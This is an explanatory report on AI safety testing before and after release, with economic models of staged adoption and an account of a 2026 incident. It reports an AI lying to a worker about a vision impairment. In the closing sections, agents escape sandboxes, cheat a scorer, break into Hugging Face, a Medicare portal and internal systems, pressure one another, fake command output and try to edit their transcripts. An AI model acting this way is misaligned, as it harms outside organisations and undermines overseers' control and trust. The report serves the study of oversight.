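# Who tests AI systems for safety before release, and at which step of adoption

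## Who can test an AI system, and the steps by which it reaches users

Safety testing an AI system means finding out what harm it could do and how well the safeguards against that harm work. Several groups share this work for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer, the company that trains the model, tests first and longest. Government institutes, independent evaluators, the firms and hospitals that adopt the system, and finally ordinary users come to the system later, and each group sees a different part of it.

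An AI system normally reaches users in steps. It starts in research and training, then goes to the developer's own staff, then to a government tester or a few chosen partners, then to business customers, and finally to consumers. Before each step, somebody decides the system is ready for the next group, and the evidence for that decision can come only from people who have already had access.

### From training to public use

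Testing begins while the model is still in training. Anthropic saved snapshots (checkpoints) of its model Claude Mythos Preview at various points during training. It also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Both appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

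The next step is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff. Much of the literature limits the term to systems that nobody outside the company can use. Under that definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once it goes on sale, even if it still writes the developer's training code. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that the term should instead depend on whether the model does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure.

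Outsiders get access to the model after the developer's staff. A government body may get it for a limited period of testing. Trusted partners are organisations that the developer picks to receive the model before a general release, or instead of one. Business customers pay for access and build the model into their own work or products, and consumers use it through an app.

Real releases skip and merge these steps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026, to outside testers that included government organisations, and then to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. It decided against general release. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in two stages in 2022, first as a version on its own servers and later as weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *The Gradient of Generative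 AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began. A release can also include more than one configuration of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) described two configurations of one new model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, so testers now have to report which configuration they tested as well as which model.

The phrase "pre-deployment testing" is therefore ambiguous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as deployed once anyone inside or outside the company can put it to economically relevant use. Other writers mean release to customers or the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, concludes that "deploy" can in most cases be read more broadly than public or commercial release. For example, a test of Mythos Preview in mid-March 2026 would fall after deployment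 to staff but before the announcement of access for partners, and the model was never deployed to the public.

The meaning of "release" matters for safety. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, points out that thieves can steal a powerful model before it has any customers, and employees can misuse it. A test just before the public launch comes too late for either. METR accepts that testing before public release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. A reference to testing "before release" is therefore clear only if it specifies whether the test came before use by staff, partners or the public.

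### GPT-2 and GPT-4

The practice of releasing a language model in stages goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, email impersonation and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released four versions that year, from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It wanted to use what it learned from each smaller model to decide on the next.

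In the meantime, four research partners worked with GPT-2 under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by terrorists and extremists. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse and a small number of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. OpenAI did not fully control the timetable, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 on their own and one group published a similar model.

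Four years later, OpenAI did not publicly release GPT-4 in successively larger versions, and did most of the testing before launch. The model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and a good deal of higher education or industry experience.

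One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In one task, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA after falsely telling him it had a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

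That finding applied only to early versions of the model. ARC could not fine-tune it (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need experiments with both fine-tuning and the released version. The Federation of American Scientists quotes ARC as calling its own testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

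### What each tester can see

The developer has the weights, the training data, every earlier version and the records of how its staff use the model, which is far more than any outsider has. But it also has a product to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest that puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also warn that members of a close-knit team may stop voicing doubts.

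A government body can bring classified knowledge to testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's member AI developers, lists classified areas among those where outside testers help most, because a developer may lack the data or expertise. A company can hardly check whether its model reveals a weapons detail that the company may not know. But the government tester sees little of how the model behaves in months of daily work at the company.

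An independent evaluator can run the same tests on rival developers' models and compare them, which no developer can do with its competitors' unreleased systems. It also has no product launch to protect. But the developer largely sets the terms of its access, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of its work. Some evaluators work more closely with developers. For example, a METR researcher recently spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

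Adopting organisations know the setting in which they will use the system. A hospital, for example, has its own patients, records and staff, which a developer's benchmark does not include. Brundage and colleagues hope that shared audits will spare such organisations from having to evaluate frontier models on their own, but they also want separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. Even thorough testing by an adopter does not show how the system was trained or what problems other customers have had.

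Users see how a system behaves in long, ordinary use by very many people for purposes the developer did not think of, which nobody can reproduce before release. But they are poor judges of some failures. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card that people check a model less as they come to trust it and as its mistakes get harder to spot. Users' complaints should therefore be better evidence of behaviour that annoys or frightens them than of plausible wrong answers.

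### Kinds of test

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, including things nobody wants it to do. One common form compares a new model with an older one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of testers checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they have already evaluated. If it does, they can use the earlier evaluation to infer something about the new model's relative risk.

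*Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or cause harm. It is more open-ended than a benchmark and depends heavily on who does it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. From early March to late June 2024, they tested successive snapshots of the model, with safeguards at different stages of completion.

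A *test of safeguards* checks whether the protections around a model hold. Many systems rely on classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes non-public versions of theirs. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways past them, including requests in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many topics, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, because a model can have them even when its safeguards hold.

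An *alignment assessment* checks whether a model takes harmful or unauthorised actions that nobody asked for. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The model passed, but Anthropic later disclosed problematic actions by early internal versions, as well as problems in its safety processes that it found after using the model internally. A day is a short time for a review, and some behaviour appears only when people give the model real work.

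In a *trial with real users*, a limited group works with the system under observation. Anthropic used reports from pilot use, together with automated monitoring, as part of its evidence on the alignment of Mythos Preview. Such reports are less systematic than a controlled trial, in which researchers decide beforehand who takes part and what to measure, but they come from actual tasks.

### Access and time

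The same test can give a weak or a strong result depending on what the tester is allowed to access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Level | What the tester can do | What this adds | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Finds dangerous abilities and jailbreaks that prompting can reach | Little |
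| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word; fine-tune it on the tester's own data | Gives better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs; brings out hidden behaviour | The tester may work out parts of the model's design |
| White-box | Inspect weights and activations (the model's internal signals as it computes); change them; fine-tune by the tester's own criteria | Can uncover behaviour that questions and answers miss entirely | Reverse engineering, or at worst loss of the weights |

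Black-box access allows deeper testing if it includes a helpful-only version of the model or lets the tester switch off the classifiers. ARC's access to GPT-4 appears to have been black-box on this scale, since ARC could test several versions of the model but could not fine-tune it. A developer can allow white-box testing without handing over a copy of the model, because testers can use a controlled interface or work at the developer's premises while the weights stay on its servers. Outside evaluators who get none of these three levels of access before release can test only the commercial product, with its usage limits and with safeguards that may hide what the underlying model can do.

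Evaluators need information as well as access. An evaluator who does not know what the developer's own tests found cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or the test. Sometimes a developer gives only an assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which helps a little, but METR still had to trust that statement.

Time is often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually cannot design new methods or repeat a test that went wrong. A longer window delays the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model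 during that time, which would leave the testers with a thorough account of a version that nobody will use.

### Testing, deciding and detecting

Testing an AI system does not give the tester the power to act on the result. Outside groups tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic included their findings in its risk assessment, but Anthropic decided to withhold the model from general release. The company said its safety policy had not required this. OpenAI launched GPT-4 before ARC had run the experiments that OpenAI itself described as necessary for a reliable judgement.

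Testers without a veto can still change a release. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found before release and developers then fixed. But testers who need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering results. Such a board would take the choice of testers away from the developer, but it would not necessarily have the power to stop a launch.

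After a release, the job of noticing harm often falls to people who ran none of the tests. OpenAI could watch public forums for misuse of GPT-2 by amateurs, but it conceded that governments and specialised security companies were better placed to track skilled, well-funded groups. When only the developer's staff have a model, hardly anyone else can notice harm. Earlier tests also become less useful as the model, the software around it and its users' habits change. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when they no longer apply.

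## How much a limited release can reveal

A developer that first gives a new system to a small group may find problems before they reach everyone else. What it finds depends on how rare the problems are, how many conversations the group has, and how closely the group resembles later users.

### The chance of seeing a rare harm

Suppose a chatbot causes a particular harm in a share p of its conversations. Each conversation then has a probability of 1 − p of being free of that harm. If the conversations are independent, the probability that n of them are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

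A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 conversations. The trial would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of showing it. A service with 1.2 billion conversations a week would produce about 12,000 cases every week. OpenAI estimates that serious distress among ChatGPT users is also rare in any one conversation but frequent across the whole service.

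Nobody knows p beforehand. If testers run n conversations and see no harm, they can use the rule of three to estimate how common harm could still be. The rule gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. This bound is the rate at which n conversations would have only a 5% chance of all being harmless, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3.

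| Test conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 harm | Upper bound on the rate if testers see no harm | Weekly cases at that bound, with 1.2 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 36,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |

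To bring the bound down to one case a week, the testers would need 3.6 billion conversations without a single case. That is three weeks of the whole service's traffic, more than any limited release can provide.

Testers usually need more conversations than the table shows, because somebody also has to notice the harm. If reviewers recognise one case in ten, they need 3 million conversations instead of 300,000. The conversations also may not be independent. If a harm depends mostly on who the user is, 300,000 conversations with 3,000 people provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

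Some harms also happen without AI. Suppose a certain kind of crisis occurs in one conversation in 100,000 for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and a new model doubles the rate. In 300,000 conversations, testers should expect six cases instead of three. But even without the new model, chance would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so a large trial could still leave testers unsure whether the model had raised the rate.

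### Early users differ from later ones

All these figures apply only if the test users are a random sample of future users, which they almost never are. The developer picks its trusted partners, and people who volunteer for a trial tend to be keen on the technology.

Suppose teenagers account for 5% of a service's conversations, and a harm occurs in one in 5,000 of their conversations but in nobody else's. The overall rate is again one in 100,000. If the developer releases the system first to security firms, it will not see this harm, whether the firms have 300,000 conversations or 300 million. The rule of three would still give a very low upper bound on the harm's rate, which would be correct for security firms but not for teenagers.

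Choosing the right test users can therefore matter more than adding more of them. In the same example, a 95% chance of seeing the harm takes 15,000 conversations with teenagers, one-twentieth as many as with a mixed group. But the developer has to suspect beforehand that teenagers are at risk, and it would be hard to justify exposing them to a suspected harm to measure it.

A group of trusted partners also leaves out the people most likely to misuse the system. Security firms may learn a lot about how well a model detects flaws in software, but their ordinary use shows little about what a criminal would try, unless they deliberately imitate one.

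### Harms that cannot be undone

A trial helps if people can see the first cases of a harm and prevent the rest. If even one case would do irreversible damage, the trial can't reveal the harm without causing that damage.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, represents an irreversible loss of human control with a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. This is nearly the same formula as the one for detection, but here more use raises the chance of losing control, whereas for an ordinary harm it raises the chance of learning about the harm in time.

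The same model separates the danger of using a system from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A limited release comes after training, so it cannot reduce the danger of training. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for a single AI agent. When harm is irreversible, catching harmful actions and undoing their effects cannot replace prevention, so somebody has to remove the agent's ability to cause the harm. A trial might still reveal warning signs, such as a failed attempt to get around a safeguard, but the developer would be relying on that safeguard to prevent the catastrophe.

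A limited release can also reduce harm without revealing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release, access through controlled online services and legal limits on use as ways to limit exposure to risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both of them the newest model, while an early release to the defender leaves the attacker one generation behind. The early release did better across the range of costs in the model, although the result depends on estimates of what each generation of AI can do. The defender would have this head start even if it reported no problems to the developer.

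### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists have studied the broader question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful, if it can learn about the harm along the way.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that causes damage in every industry using it, and some of those industries cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

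Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current belief that there will be a disaster, and λ is the rate at which it arrives if there is one, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. If no disaster happens, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

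An industry should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the current chance of disaster, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the discounted cost of being stuck. The chance of disaster shrinks over time, and the gain grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, so every industry eventually switches. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage switch first.

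In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output and that half the industries using the new technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. Faster progress slows adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay gives up little compared with very large future benefits. At 2.6%, even the safest industry would wait about 18 years under their equation, partly because the old and new technologies start out equally good. The dates depend heavily on such assumptions, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are very uncertain.

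Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation might be a disaster for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which industries with low potential damage can adopt freely and others must wait until a set date.

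In this model, learning depends only on time, so the warning comes at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but if AI is harmful, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it in the first period, people discover the harm with probability x, so they learn nothing if no one adopts it, however long they wait.

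Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 5, adoption is reversible, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If the chance is 30%, full adoption in the first period has an expected loss of 0.5, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so society can stop if it is. The expected gain in the second period is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.63, which exceeds the loss.

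In general, full adoption is worthwhile if b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, where μ is the chance of harm and δ is the weight on the second period. That gives a limit for μ of (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), about 32% in this example. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from his own payoff formula.)

The results change if adoption is irreversible. Gans compares each case with a society that has no way to learn. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage even without further evidence.

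| How society learns | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| In the laboratory, with time | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

The two papers therefore disagree about whether the chance of discovering harm depends on how many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it does not, so waiting provides information without wider use, while Gans assumes it does, so waiting provides none. Gans's argument is limited by whether adoption can be reversed, since even an optimist should slow down if it cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn or may increase the risk, and they leave experiments in a few industries to future work.

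Each assumption suits different harms. A biologist can check whether a model gives dangerous instructions before the public uses it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, summarises Gans's view that misinformation, disruption to education and job losses are hard to assess without real use. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for products such as drugs, where the process under study is much the same in the laboratory as outside. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless at first, even in a limited release, but change how people behave once it is in wide use.

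Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, the first testers should be those who can study a system without putting it into general use, such as the developer, government institutes and independent evaluators. The industries where failure does the least damage should come next. But their model does not include anyone who does this testing, and a delay would reveal very little if nobody ran tests during it.

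On Gans's assumption, the first testers are large numbers of ordinary users, and governments need to be ready to react quickly when something goes wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said something similar about AI's risks in a 2025 interview: "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The people harmed may never have agreed to be testers.

Gans's case for full adoption also depends on the chance of discovery rising in proportion to use. But by the detection formula, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing in 300,000 representative conversations. On a service with 1.2 billion conversations a week, that is 0.025% of one week's traffic, and Gans's assumption would put the chance of discovery at 0.025% as well. So a small but representative trial can reveal most of what full adoption would, with far less exposure,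 except for extremely rare harms and those that appear only at scale. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself has called for small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### Required tests, liability and approval

A developer may not want to run a trial even when it is cheap and useful. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that decides how novel to make an algorithm and whether to try it on a small group before releasing it to everyone. In the model, more novel algorithms have more uncertain side effects. The paper assumes that a trial on any group, however small, reveals these effects completely.

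The developer counts only its own share of the harm rather than the harm to everyone. When uncertainty is very low, immediate release is better for both the developer and society, and when it is very high, a trial is better for both. In between, the developer releases the algorithm immediately, although society would be better off with a trial first.

Requiring official approval does not fully stop developers from making their algorithms too novel. Making them pay for the harm would, if they could pay any amount. But in practice a company's liability is limited, so it has less reason to worry about the worst outcomes. The 2023 paper therefore recommends a mandatory trial together with liability. The trial reveals the harm before general release, and liability gives the developer a reason to design the algorithm carefully and withdraw it if the results are bad. The main drawback is a delay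 for algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since changed their recommendation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, allows for developers who are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator is. Liability then works poorly, because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay much. A tax on expected harm would have to account for the developer's beliefs, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. They now recommend that the regulator require a trial when uncertainty is high and use the results to decide whether to allow general release.

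They also drop the assumption that a tiny trial reveals everything. The chance of learning from a trial with m users is now (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and a trial with 25% of κ has a 50% chance. The first users add the most to this chance, as in the detection formula. When a trial is needed, the socially optimal size is smaller than the developer would choose, because the developer ignores most of the harm that test users cause to others. If release is irreversible, a trial has no value, and the regulator can only allow the algorithm or forbid it.

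Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of this kind of trial. But all households in their model are identical, so the results for a few are a good guide to the results for the rest. Real users differ, so the experience of the software maintainers that got Mythos would be fair evidence for giving it to similar organisations, but much weaker evidence for giving it to the public.

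Other recent models let the regulator adjust the limit over time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that adaptive quotas work best when the regulator is still learning about the technology and does not know what else companies have learned. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns by using a technology and by waiting. Use is risky because it is irreversible, but people are impatient, so waiting also has a drawback. The paper recommends a speed limit that changes with the evidence and holds up under different assumptions about how companies learn. Under such a rule, a regulator would not have to decide in advance whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are right. It would still need evidence from the group whose limit it is considering raising, because a year of trouble-free use by security firms would not justify raising the limit for teenagers.

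## Inside the developer: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a program for running code. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The model behind most of the activity was for internal research only, so a safety test timed to a public launch would not have covered it.

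### From the first warnings to the breach

The first sign of trouble came two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can reach. On 26 May, an agent got onto the internet from an environment where OpenAI had not allowed internet access. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents.

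By 4 July, the agents were using the shared service so heavily that it went down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. But the people leading the response did not realise the agents had been running a message board, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

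By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The next day, one of them broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials publicly exposed online and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then resumed attacking OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

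Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, when it detected unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. They made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026).

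Hugging Face could defend its servers, but only OpenAI could stop the tests. OpenAI had a chance in early July, when the security team already had an incident open, but the people who had seen the May warnings and the people handling the outage did not combine what they knew.

### A test with fewer safeguards than the product

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that agents with a large reasoning budget rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

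Most of the agents had already cheated to get the hidden answers. But some had read online that ExploitGym's scorer also checks whether a model used the intended weakness, and they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, partly to find a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the attacks could not have raised the agents' scores.

Some agents refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Others were easily persuaded. One agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it had permission. Testing a single agent would probably have missed this problem.

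OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, adding the software and standing instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT cut the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's customers therefore had more protection from its models than Hugging Face did. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff, but not these tests.

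### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could talk to staff and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

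They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In his summary of the findings, the Redwood investigator Ryan Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat across ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

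The agents also deliberately faked command output in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. The fakes that the investigators saw were all simple trials and easy to spot, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, investigators who rely on transcripts need to know that the agents could not alter them. Here, agents tried to edit the records afterwards, but the investigators saw no sign that they had succeeded in changing the originals.

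OpenAI requested the investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

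METR took no payment, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. The findings on what the agents did that week therefore have independent support. The public has only OpenAI's account of why it overlooked the earlier signs. One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash.

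METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, covering whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause. These investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has given a partial answer, finding that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. An outside team with access to the training data could check that explanation.

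### How long other incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI took even longer to notice an incident in Australia. On 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and private files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

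| Incident | Start | Who noticed | Time until OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access during training | 26 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | A few days at most |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, on 11 August | 54 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| Forbidden internet access during training | 20 September | OpenAI's automated monitor, the same day | 15 minutes |

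The fast detection in May did little good because the information did not reach the people who needed it. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until 30 days after OpenAI did. In a separate case, an internal OpenAI model told to keep its benchmark results private got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

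After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three organizations were affected and that the evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, so some may have gone unreported for more than three months.

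These delays make it hard to say how common such incidents are. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations whose systems its agents had affected. Some of the agents had used exposed passwords, and others had got around paywalls. OpenAI's review of past activity, which it expects to take several months, will probably find more incidents.

### The alert of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to work out from a few clues who had written a blog post. It got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

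But it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had told its responders to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that those alerts were false. The delay in September suggests the difficult part was deciding what the alert meant and who should act on it.

OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way. The monitor had sometimes rated these cases as less serious than OpenAI expected. In some of them, the review had treated an agent's failure to find the information it was searching for as a sign that it had not reached the internet. This was the wrong test, because an agent can send a request to an outside computer and get nothing useful back.

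The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. By the time it resumed on 1 October, it had added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent this kind of access. It said the model involved would not go back into training.

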